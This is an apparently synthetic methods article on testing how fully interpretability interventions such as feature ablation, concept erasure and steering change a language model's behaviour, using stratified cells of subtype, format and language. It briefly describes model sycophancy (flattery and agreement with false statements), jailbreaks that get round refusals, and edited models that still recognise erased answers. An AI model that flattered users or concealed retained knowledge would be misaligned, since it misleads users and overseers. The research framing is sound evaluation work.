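# Testing which parts of a behaviour an interpretability intervention covers, with stratified and perturbed test sets

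## What an intervention claims, and why one test set cannot check it

An interpretability intervention is a change to a neural network's internal activations or weights, made to alter a behaviour. Most current work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some interventions aim to remove knowledge of, for instance, copyrighted books or dangerous substances. Others weaken or strengthen a tendency, such as flattering the user or refusing a request. Researchers then test the model on a set of prompts to measure how much the behaviour has changed. These prompts often closely resemble the ones used to develop the intervention.

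Work on knowledge removal shows what a single test set can miss. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, erased topics such as Harry Potter from two language models and wrote every test question in an open and a multiple-choice form. When asked for Harry Potter's middle name, for example, the model had to produce "James" unaided in the open form and pick it from a list that also offered John, Sirius and Lily in the multiple-choice form. After several of the erasure methods, a model that failed nearly all the open questions still chose the right option clearly more often than chance. A researcher who had asked only open questions would have reported that the knowledge was gone. An earlier paper with two of the same authors, *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), measured the success of its erasure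 only on open questions, so it did not test whether the models could still pick the right answer from a list.

### Activations, features and three kinds of intervention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds its own output. The model's weights are numbers, fixed after training, that determine what each layer computes, and its activations are the numbers computed while it runs. At any layer, the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model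 exchange information. Because each layer adds to this sum, a researcher can also add or subtract a vector at one layer, and all later layers will compute with the altered sum.

Single entries of the vector seldom have a clear meaning, since one entry may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the standard two steps. An encoder turns the activation h into a longer list of numbers, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where the function σ sets most entries to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as W_dec z + b_dec. Training favours a close reconstruction with few non-zero entries in z. With dᵢ for the i-th direction in the decoder and ε for whatever the SAE fails to reproduce, the activation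 becomes

h = b_dec + Σ zᵢdᵢ + ε.

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and zᵢ is how strongly it is active on the current input. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that strongly activate it, or at the words it makes the model more likely to write.

Feature ablation sets chosen features to zero while the model runs. If S is the set of chosen features, this amounts to subtracting their contribution:

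h′ = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the features i in S.

Chanin and colleagues keep the error term ε in place when they do this, so that the output changes only because of the features they removed.

Concept erasure changes representations or weights so that a concept can no longer be read from them or used. Its simplest form is a projection,

h′ = Ph, with P = I − vvᵀ,

where v is a direction of length one that carries the concept and I is the identity matrix. The projection deletes the part of h that lies along v and keeps the rest: if v = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Gur-Arieh and colleagues trace this approach to work on gender bias in word vectors. Their own method edits the weights, which makes the change permanent, and it uses SAE features to decide what to take out.

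Steering adds a fixed vector to push the behaviour one way:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activation on prompts that show the behaviour and the average on prompts that do not.

None of the three operations guarantees an equal effect on all the inputs that elicit a behaviour. Ablating a feature changes nothing on inputs where the feature is inactive, because zᵢ is already zero. Projecting out v changes nothing when the activation has no component along v. Steering adds the same αv on every input, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the effect can be large on one input and almost absent on another.

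### Claims about a population of inputs

The claim that an intervention "removes the model's knowledge of Harry Potter" covers every possible question about Harry Potter. Barez and colleagues make this explicit by treating a behaviour B as a collection of inputs, x ~ B, together with a performance measure M, such as the share of correct answers. The effect of an intervention on a single input, s(x), is M before the intervention minus M after it. The effect on the behaviour is the average of s(x) over B.

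The claim that a set of features is necessary for a behaviour means that the behaviour fails without them. As a score,

necessity = 1 − (average of M over B after ablation) / (average of M over B before ablation).

The score is 1 if ablation removes all of the performance and 0 if it removes none. Sufficiency has two senses. Barez and colleagues replace the activations of everything outside the chosen components with reference values and measure how much of the behaviour survives. In steering, a vector is sufficient if adding it is enough to produce the behaviour. All of these definitions average over the whole of B, but an experiment averages only over the prompts in the test set. Generalising from the test set to B requires a reason to think that the intervention affects untested inputs in the same way as tested ones.

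Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as an example. Suppose that replacing the activations at some layer makes a model refuse harmful requests more often. The researcher may then claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The experiment does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal. Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. One recurring pattern was generalising findings beyond the single distribution of prompts they came from. The count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" causally, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may use such words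 by convention.

The step can fail because a model may have more than one route to the same output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind activation patching, a technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another. One is that the targeted components account for all the causal pathways. The paper cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, who patched ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in GPT-2 Small and did not state that the circuit they found included all the pathways. If a model uses one route for some prompts in a population and another for the rest, an ablation that blocks the first route will look complete on any test set drawn only from the prompts that use it.

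An intervention can pass a sufficiency test through a path that the unmodified model leaves unused. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives a small example in which activations have three coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the output but normally stays at zero. The third carries the difference that the model actually uses. Suppose one input has the activation (0, 0, 0) and another has (1, 0, 1), and we copy only the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the second input to the first. The result is (½, ½, 0). The output changes because the second coordinate is now active, even though the third has not moved. Success on this input therefore gives little basis for predicting what the intervention will do on inputs where the later layers are in a different state.

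### Missing inputs and misleading averages

A test can overstate what an intervention does if the test set leaves out part of the population, such as multiple-choice questions or prompts in languages other than English. Adding more prompts of the kinds already included doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate more precise for the part of the population already being tested. Even a random sample from the whole population can miss a small subset. Suslik and colleagues used fifty questions per topic for their final test. A random sample of that size will miss a subset that makes up 1% of the population about three times in five, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

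A test can also include the failing inputs and lose them in the average. Let the effect on each prompt run from 0, for no change, to 1, for complete removal (a later section gives the exact removal score), and compare two interventions:

90% of prompts fully fixed, 10% untouched: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

every prompt nine-tenths fixed: 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9

The two interventions have the same average score but very different effects. The first leaves the behaviour at full strength on a tenth of the prompts, so anyone who finds that kind of prompt can get the behaviour every time by asking in the same way. With the second, a trace of the behaviour remains on every prompt. For dangerous knowledge, this difference may decide whether the intervention is of any use. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If the failing kind made up 2% of the test set instead of 10%, the first intervention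 would score 0.98.

The two errors need different remedies. A researcher can correct a misleading average by splitting the existing results by prompt type, if someone recorded each prompt's type. To correct for missing inputs, someone has to think of what is missing and write new prompts.

### Subtypes, perturbations and coverage

The inputs that belong to one behaviour can differ in content or in form. A subtype is a kind of case within the target behaviour. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated two subtypes of sycophancy, the tendency of models to please the user: sycophantic agreement, in which the model goes along with what the user says, and sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user. Across several models and datasets, they found that the two lie along distinct directions in the activations and that they could strengthen or suppress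 either one without affecting the other. A vector that stops a model from agreeing with false statements may therefore leave its flattery intact, and a test set of only false statements would not reveal this.

A perturbation is a change of wording, format or language that keeps the meaning of the request the same. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, use the fact that Stephen King was born in 1947. A direct question, a sentence with a blank and a multiple-choice item can all test this fact, but the correct output is "1947" for the first two and a letter such as "A" for the third. An intervention that only makes the model less likely to write "1947" does not directly affect how likely it is to write the letter.

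The distinction affects what a researcher may expect before running the test. Agreement and praise are different acts, and it is an open question whether one intervention should alter both. Two wordings of the same question have the same meaning, so anyone who claims to have removed the knowledge should expect the same result for both. Barez and colleagues propose a score for this consistency. For each prompt, they collect paraphrases and compute 1 − Var(s)/E(s²), where s is the intervention's effect on each paraphrase, then average over prompts. The score is 1 if the effect is identical in every wording, even if the intervention removes only a twentieth of the behaviour.

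Barez and colleagues define behavioural coverage as the share of inputs in B for which the size of the effect, |s(x)|, is at least τ. In the arithmetic above, with τ at 0.5, the intervention that leaves a tenth of the prompts untouched has a coverage of 0.9, and the other has a coverage of 1. The share does not identify which inputs failed, so they also advise examining those inputs directly. The formula ignores the sign of the effect, so an input can count as covered even if the intervention pushed it the wrong way.

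For these reasons, it is more useful to define coverage as a set of cells, where each cell is a combination of subtype, format and language, such as "sycophantic praise, open question, French". An intervention covers a cell if it has the claimed effect there, in the claimed direction, and the size of the effect meets a threshold that the researcher fixed beforehand. Readers can then check whether the list of covered cells includes the use they have in mind.

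Coverage concerns inputs inside the target behaviour. Damage outside it is collateral damage, which a researcher has to measure with other prompts. After erasing Harry Potter, Suslik and colleagues also asked about neighbouring topics, such as which wizard leads the Fellowship in Tolkien's Middle-earth, where the model should still answer Gandalf. A good result on one measure does not imply a good result on the other. An edit that affects only open questions about Harry Potter may leave answers about Tolkien intact and still miss half the cells, while an edit that reduced the model to gibberish would cover every cell but also ruin its answers about Tolkien. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, score an intervention's success separately from the coherence of the text the model then writes, and they found that successful interventions often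 made the text less coherent.

The researcher has to decide where the target behaviour ends before running the test. Vennemeyer and colleagues included genuine agreement in their comparison, where the model agrees with the user because the user is right. If the target is sycophancy, a fall in agreement is a success when the user is wrong and an unwanted side effect when the user is right.

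## Building the test set: subtypes, wordings, formats and languages

After deciding where the target behaviour ends, the researcher turns that decision into a list of prompts. They first write the claim as a sentence that states its scope, then list the subtypes it covers and choose which forms of prompt to vary. Each combination of subtype and form is a cell. Before testing the intervention, the researcher reserves some cells and checks how well the unedited model does in each cell.

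Two papers from 2020 worked out much of this method on unmodified language systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a grid with a row for each ability a system needs, such as handling negation, and a column for each type of test. One column holds invariance tests, which change something that should not matter. For example, replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline should not change whether a classifier rates the tweet as positive. Google's commercial classifier changed its rating after 20.8% of such swaps. The grid helps test writers notice gaps. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapted CheckList's perturbations to large language models.

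In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing test items that changed the right answer. For example, changing "two" to "three" makes a true caption about two dogs false. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

When testing an intervention, invariance tests check its coverage and contrast sets can check for unwanted side effects. For example, replacing "chess" with "draughts" in "How does a king move in chess?" makes it a question about another game, and an intervention against chess knowledge should not change the model's answer to the new question.

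### The claim and its subtypes

Suppose a researcher ablates a set of SAE features for chess and wants to say that the model no longer knows the game. "The intervention removes knowledge of chess" is too loose to test. A claim with a defined scope would be: "Setting these features to zero stops this model from answering questions about the rules of chess and about chess players, in open and four-option form, in English and Swahili." This claim covers only the kinds of prompt it lists, so it leaves open whether the model can still analyse a position or answer questions about chess in French.

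Researchers can use theory to pick subtypes, by asking which cases might rely on different information inside the model. In the invented example, a question about which piece can jump over others concerns how the game works, while a question about whom Bobby Fischer beat in 1972 concerns a named person. Features found in texts about moves and captures may be inactive when the prompt contains only a name and a year. Earlier findings can also suggest subtypes. For example, sycophantic agreement and praise turned out to lie along distinct directions, and a direction that separates true from false statements in one domain may fail in another.

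The researcher should also read the model's outputs to find subtypes missing from the first list. For example, answers to a hundred varied prompts about chess might mention openings, famous computers or chess in films. Any knowledge that survives in the edited model's answers also suggests a subtype. Gardner and colleagues accept looking at model outputs for a handful of trial items to learn which phenomena are worth the effort. They advise against it while experts write the actual test, because the items would then drift towards one model's quirks. A researcher who discovers a subtype from a failure therefore needs to write new prompts for it.

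### Making paraphrases and checking them

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change to a prompt as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. This works well for factual questions. Prompts that invite flattery have no single right answer, so building a sycophancy test requires judging whether the original and changed prompts make the same request.

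Language models now write most paraphrases for tests of this kind. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model rewrites each question several times. A filter then removes near-copies by dividing the number of words two versions share by the length of the shorter one and keeping only versions that score below 0.8. Finally, a pair is kept only if a judge model rates both versions as asking for the same information and a separate model classifies each as following from the other. Human annotators read about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and judged that the two questions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

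Small error rates in rewording add up when each fact has several rewordings. If each of four rewordings has a 5% chance of changing the meaning, independently of the others, the chance that all four preserve it is 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. Nearly one fact in five would then have at least one faulty rewording, and a failure on that rewording could look like a gap in the intervention.

Instructions to the rewriting model can prevent some errors. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asks for five versions of each question and forbids negations. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, also tells the model to keep names, numbers, grammatical gender and the strength of every claim, so that "sometimes" does not become "often".

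Karne's data also show that an automatic filter can let many faulty paraphrases through. Every paraphrase had to score at least 0.80 for similarity in meaning, as measured by the multilingual model LaBSE. Native speakers then judged whether each remaining paraphrase kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian. They found a fault in the meaning of 74 of the 300 Serbian sentences, although the average similarity score for Serbian was 0.92. Most of their corrections changed only a few words. A researcher who had trusted the filter would have blamed some of these faults on how the tested model handles Serbian.

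Human checks need some protection from researcher bias. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators judged each pair separately. They finished before anyone ran the models, and nobody told them which verdict would favour the benchmark. Karne's validators overlapped on 100 sentences per language, so their agreement could be measured. For Serbian, they agreed on 77. When both validators corrected the same sentence differently, the version used depended on whether the sentence's index number was even or odd, so no one could choose the more convenient one.

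A judge model is cheaper than a panel of native speakers, but agreement with humans is a poor measure of its quality when nearly all the items are labelled correctly. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) examined pairs of sentences in which one should be more acceptable than the other. On the English set, judge models that chose between the two sentences agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of pairs. But they caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose official label most people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. There were only 19 such pairs, so these percentages are rough.

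Tang and Qu have more data for their other finding. Across English and Quebec French, language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that the study's main judge model flagged than on the pairs it accepted, even though humans supported the labels of both groups. Deleting the flagged pairs made the benchmark easier. If judge models treat paraphrases the same way, they will tend to reject sound but unusual wordings, which matter most for testing coverage.

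The researcher should therefore measure both kinds of error a judge can make. Adding paraphrases with an altered number or a missing "not" shows how many bad items it accepts, and having a person read a sample of the rejected items gives an estimate of how many good ones it discards. For *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues compared a judge model with three expert annotators on typos, deleted words and split or merged words, and found 94% agreement. The judge rejected only five of 2,400 items, which suggests that the annotators rejected some items that it accepted.

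A paraphrase can preserve a test item's meaning and still change its difficulty. Romanou and colleagues found that model-written paraphrases reduced accuracy little and sometimes improved it. They suggest that the rewriting may make the language more standard, or that models may do better on text written by models. Five paraphrases written by a model may also differ less from one another than five written by different people, so adding some human-written ones is worthwhile.

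Adding typos to prompts requires a list of words to leave unaltered. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, never altered negations, question words or anything containing a digit. Two annotators then read 300 altered questions and found that all of them kept their meaning. Random edits can also miss every word in a short question and leave it unchanged. *M3-Test* nominally had 661,500 inputs per model, counting changes to images as well as to text, but only 384,069 were distinct. Counting an unchanged prompt as a robustness test inflates the result, because nothing about the prompt was varied.

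### Changing the format, the option order and the language

The researcher turns an open question into a four-option one by adding three wrong answers of the same type as the right one, such as three other pieces or three players of the same era. The researcher can then show the options without the question to people or another model. If they pick the right answer more than a quarter of the time, something in the options gives it away. The two formats also differ in ways unrelated to knowledge. Guessing yields 25% correct with four options and close to 0% in the open form. The options also add chess words to the prompt, which may activate features that the question alone would not.

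Open answers need a grader that accepts "Spassky" as well as "Boris Spassky". Wan and Wang re-examined 71 answers that their automatic grading had marked as failures and found four that it should have accepted. In a test of knowledge removal, an overly strict grader makes the intervention look better than it is, because it counts correct answers as forgotten.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question matters because an intervention can bias the model toward one letter. A model that always answers "A" scores 100% if the right answer is always first and 0% if it never is. If there are four options and the right answer appears in each position equally often, the model scores 25%, the same as guessing. The researcher has to update the answer key with each shuffle and rewrite options such as "both of the above", whose meaning depends on the order.

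A native speaker should check each translation. The minimum is a back-translation, in which a second translator who has not seen the original translates the text back into English and the researcher compares the two English versions. A researcher who does not read the language can find omissions and wrong numbers this way, but learns little about whether the translation sounds natural. If the same model translates in both directions, it may also reverse its own mistake, so the error does not show up in the comparison.

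Even a correct translation can alter the test. The German word for the knight, *Springer*, means "jumper", so a German question about which piece can jump over others nearly gives away the answer. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so "Bobby Fischer" looks the same in an English and a Swahili prompt, while the words for the pieces and their moves change. Switching to Swahili is therefore a milder perturbation for questions about people than for questions about rules, and a difference in results between the two may be due to this rather than to how the model stores them.

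Translating a test item often changes its script as well as its language. If an intervention works in English but fails in Russian, either change could be the cause. Transliteration changes only the script, but few languages are commonly written in two scripts.

### Feature labels across languages, scripts and rewordings

Serbian is one of those few. Its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Karne used this to test the labels of SAE features. In most model-inspection tools, labels such as "Olympic athletes" are written by a language model. Anyone who chooses features to ablate by their labels assumes that each feature is active wherever the labelled concept appears.

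The test set starts from 300 sentences in FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about a hundred each from news, educational texts and travel guides. Every sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each of these four variants has three conditions: the original, a paraphrase, and a random partner (an unrelated sentence in the same language and script whose length differs by at most three words). The total is 300 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 texts.

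For each text, Karne recorded which features were active at the last token in every layer of Google's Gemma-3-27B. The similarity of two texts is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. Each comparison changes a chosen property and keeps as much else the same as possible.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin originals | 0.73 |
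| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian originals | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The random partners in the last row provide a baseline of 0.13. Compared with that, 0.39 shows that a good part of the active features stay active when the form changes completely but the meaning does not. Changing the script had less effect than rewording. Karne's smaller study, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), found the same with 30 sets of sentences. Cyrillic needs 2.26 tokens per word and Latin 1.98, but this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap.

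Karne then tested single features instead of sets, selecting those that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence and whose labels described content, not spelling or language. "Miss rate" is Karne's term for how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
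|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In the deepest layer tested, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Across all features, the miss rates for the two Serbian scripts were nearly equal at layer 16, but at layer 53 the Cyrillic rate was 1.35 times the Latin rate (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). The features missed a form more often the rarer it was on the web, according to rough estimates. Russian makes up 6–7% of pages in a large web archive and Serbian under 0.3%, and most Serbian text online is in Latin script. Karne suggests scarcity in the training data as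 the cause but did not test this.

The comparison of English with Serbian somewhat overstates the difference, because Karne chose features that responded to the English original and the Russian paraphrase. This favours rewordings in those two languages. Neither Serbian script had this advantage, so the comparison between the scripts is fair. Karne also checked 60 misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples, but the missed sentence contained the concept named by the label in only 58%. In the other cases, the feature had responded to something in the English and Russian versions that its label did not mention. The miss rate therefore includes both cases where a feature failed to respond to its labelled concept and cases where the label was incomplete.

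A researcher who chose features for ablation by their labels and tested them only on reworded English would find them active in most cases. The researcher would not learn that the features were inactive, and so could not be ablated, in a third of the Serbian Cyrillic cases. Karne did not ablate any features, so the effect on the model's answers is unknown. When a labelled feature is inactive, other features may also carry the same content, and the model would then keep the knowledge despite the ablation.

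### Full crossing and covering arrays

Full crossing tests every combination of settings. The invented chess example has three factors with two settings each: facts about rules or people, open or four-option questions, and English or Swahili. The researcher writes 60 facts of each kind and puts each fact into five wordings. Each of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells then holds 60 × 5 = 300 prompts, for 2,400 in all.

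| Cell (invented example) | Subtype | Format | Language | Prompts | In a pairwise array |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules | Open | English | 300 | yes |
| 2 | Rules | Open | Swahili | 300 | no |
| 3 | Rules | Four options | English | 300 | no |
| 4 | Rules | Four options | Swahili | 300 | yes |
| 5 | People | Open | English | 300 | no |
| 6 | People | Open | Swahili | 300 | yes |
| 7 | People | Four options | English | 300 | yes |
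| 8 | People | Four options | Swahili | 300 | no |

The researcher varies option order within the four-option cells, so that each letter is correct on 75 of the 300 prompts. Option order is not a fourth factor in this layout because open questions have no options to order. Software testers handle such cases by declaring some combinations invalid. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with 36 possible combinations, 34 of them valid, and names tools that generate test plans, such as ACTS and PICT.

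Full crossing takes more work with each added factor. Four factors with three settings each already make 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A covering array is a smaller set of combinations that still includes every pair of settings, or every triple if needed. *A New Approach to Speed up Combinatorial Search Strategies* (2019) shows that nine combinations are enough to include all the pairs for those four factors. The last column of the chess table marks a covering array of four cells, in which rules and people each appear in both formats and both languages, and each format appears in both languages.

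*TestifAI* (2026) points out that the method assumes most failures depend on only one or two settings. The US standards agency NIST reports this pattern for conventional software, where it has not seen a failure that needed more than six conditions at once. It also warns that testing pairs is not enough, and recommends covering every combination of four to six settings when the stakes justify it. The number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, for n factors with v settings each and combinations of t settings, so adding factors requires few extra tests compared with adding settings or raising t.

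In the chess example, suppose the ablation fails only for questions about people, with four options, in Swahili. The marked array covers each pair of these settings but omits cell 8, which combines all three, so the test would miss the failure.

Wan and Wang measured how often this kind of omission matters. They tested every item under all 400 combinations of 20 image degradations and 20 question degradations, which showed what any smaller test would have missed. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each degradation alone, the models got 26–29% wrong under at least one combination. Pairwise arrays of 25 tests found only 53–57% of these questions. With the same number of tests, starting with the strongest degradations found 65–68%, and using an order based on where other models had failed found about 80%.

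These percentages come from unedited models that process images, and they count a question as affected if it fails at least once in 400 tries. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, so most were not due to chance. The ranking of the methods is also useful for testing interventions, because choosing the next tests from a record of where earlier interventions failed may work better than spreading them evenly over pairs.

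A covering array also leaves some cells without prompts, and the researcher cannot list those cells as covered when reporting coverage cell by cell. It therefore makes sense to fully cross the factors that the claim names, and to use a covering array for minor variations within each cell, such as typos, politeness, punctuation and the position of the question in the prompt. In the chess example, running all 2,400 short prompts is quick, and checking the Swahili takes more work.

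### Reserved cells and the baseline

Finding an intervention involves many choices, such as which features to ablate and in which layers. A researcher who makes these choices by looking at results in a cell will fit the intervention to that cell, even unintentionally. Researchers therefore need to reserve some cells that they use neither to find nor to tune the intervention. These cells test it on a form or subtype that played no part in its design, whereas holding back a random fifth of the prompts in every cell only tests it on new facts in familiar forms.

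In the invented chess example, the researcher chooses and tunes the features on a separate collection of English questions about other chess facts, and reserves the four Swahili cells for testing. Reserving only cell 8 would make the test weaker, since the researcher would already have seen Swahili in three other cells. The test also isn't independent if one wording of "Which piece can jump over others?" is used to tune the intervention and another is used to test it. Wan and Wang handled a similar problem when they learned their test order from earlier results. They kept all questions about the same image on the same side of the split. A reserved cell also works only once. If the researcher looks at the Swahili results and then adds three more features, the next Swahili score is part of tuning and not an independent test.

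Before applying the intervention, the researcher runs the unedited model on every prompt. If it scores 26% on four-option Swahili questions about people, where guessing yields 25%, the model has almost no knowledge to remove in that cell. The edited model will score about the same, which could be mistaken for coverage, so the correct entry for the cell is "not testable". The researcher can write easier questions, use a stronger model or drop the cell from the claim.

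An adequate average can hide unstable answers to individual questions. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 unedited models on four benchmarks. Rewording usually changed accuracy by no more than about five percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions the verdict on the original wording differed from the verdict on most of the paraphrases. An edited model that fails on one wording of a fact may therefore have failed on it before the edit, so the test needs a baseline from the unedited model for each prompt as well as for the cell.

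Many researchers keep only the questions that the unedited model answers correctly, a selection that has to be made before the intervention. Requiring correct answers to all five wordings works better than requiring one, because a question that the model got right once by luck will often look "forgotten" on the next attempt. However, a strict rule narrows the claim to fewer questions. Wan and Wang required a correct answer to the clean version and to all 40 versions with a single change, which left 658 of 1,500 questions for the best of their four models and 145 for the weakest. In the chess example, the same rule could leave 50 facts in an English cell and 15 in the matching Swahili one, so the two cells would no longer contain the same questions. The researcher can avoid this by comparing the languages only on facts that pass in both, and can also report how many facts dropped out of each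 cell.

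## Measuring the effect in each cell

After recording the baseline, the researcher applies the intervention and runs the same prompts again. For each cell, the researcher uses the scores before and after to calculate the share of the behaviour that the intervention removed, estimates how much of the result could be due to chance, and runs control experiments to check what caused it.

### The removal score

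Raw accuracy is hard to compare across formats because guessing works better in some than in others. If a model falls from 85% to 25% on four-option questions, its accuracy has dropped by only 71%, although it has no knowledge left to lose. The removal score measures the fall relative to chance:

R = 1 − (after − chance) / (before − chance)

R is 0 if the intervention changed nothing and 1 if it brought the score down to chance. Suslik and colleagues use the same calculation, with chance at 0 for open questions and 0.25 for multiple choice, but they cut off values below 0 or above 1. Keeping those values is more informative, because a negative R means that the edited model answers better than the original. An R well above 1 means that it picks the right option less often than chance, so it may still recognise the answer and avoid it.

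The table applies the formula to the invented example in which a researcher ablates SAE features for chess. A later subsection explains the intervals in the last column.

| Cell (invented example) | Before | After | Chance | R | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules, open, English | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| 2. Rules, open, Swahili | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.41 to 0.79 |
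| 3. Rules, four options, English | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.38 |
| 4. Rules, four options, Swahili | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 |
| 5. People, open, English | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| 6. People, open, Swahili | 0.05 | – | 0 | not testable | – |
| 7. People, four options, English | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.46 |
| 8. People, four options, Swahili | 0.30 | – | 0.25 | not testable | – |

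A researcher who tested only open questions in English would report an average R of 0.88, compared with 0.48 over the six testable cells. The ablation removed nine-tenths of the model's ability to state the rules in English, but only a fifth of its ability to pick them from a list.

Cells 6 and 8 have no score because the unedited model scored barely above chance in them. In cell 8, the baseline is only 0.05 above chance. R would be 0.60 if the edited model scored 0.27 and −0.40 if it scored 0.32, yet a gap of five points between two runs could easily be luck. In cell 6, the unedited model gave 15 right answers out of 300. If the edit removed all 15, R would be 1, but that result would cover only a handful of facts. The researcher should decide before the test how far above chance a baseline must be for a cell to receive a score, for instance 0.20.

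The chance level also needs checking. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example where the answer options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model can pick the soda can without seeing the question because it is the only drink. If clues like this let a guesser score 40% in cell 3 of the chess example, R would be 0.27 instead of 0.20. Assumed chance levels can be badly wrong. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on data from industrial robots, a simple method that uses no language model still scored 37% on one type of question after scores were corrected for chance, which would be impossible if the assumed chance level were right.

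Showing people the options without the question, as when checking for giveaways, also measures the chance level for the formula. In the chess example, a person who has never played gives a better estimate than a language model, because the model may use its knowledge of chess to infer the question.

A model that is shown the question can also answer correctly by ruling out implausible options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) separates this from recognising the answer by pooling the options of several questions. With five questions of four options each, the model chooses from 20 options, and a guess is right one time in 20. A model that recognises the answer stays just as accurate, as long as no other option in the pool also fits the question. The fall in accuracy shows how many points came from elimination. In cells 3 and 7, this would help show how much of the remaining accuracy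 comes from knowledge of chess.

Steering often aims to raise a behaviour. The matching score is then the share of the remaining headroom that the intervention uses:

H = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Suppose a vector raises a model's refusal rate from 60% to 90% on one kind of harmful request and from 10% to 40% on another. Both rates rise by 30 points, but H, the rise divided by the headroom (the largest rise possible), is 0.75 for the first kind and 0.33 for the second. If the model already refuses 98% of the requests in a cell, there is almost no headroom and the cell is not testable.

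When steering reduces a behaviour, R still works if "chance" means how often the model would do the same thing anyway. In a test of sycophantic agreement, this is how often the model endorses the false statement when the user has expressed no opinion.

### Errors in grading

R can be no more accurate than the grading of the answers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The models answered trivia questions and then received one of four scripted replies, in which the user expressed plain doubt ("Are you sure?"), claimed to be an expert, was upset by the answer, or reported that everyone else disagreed.

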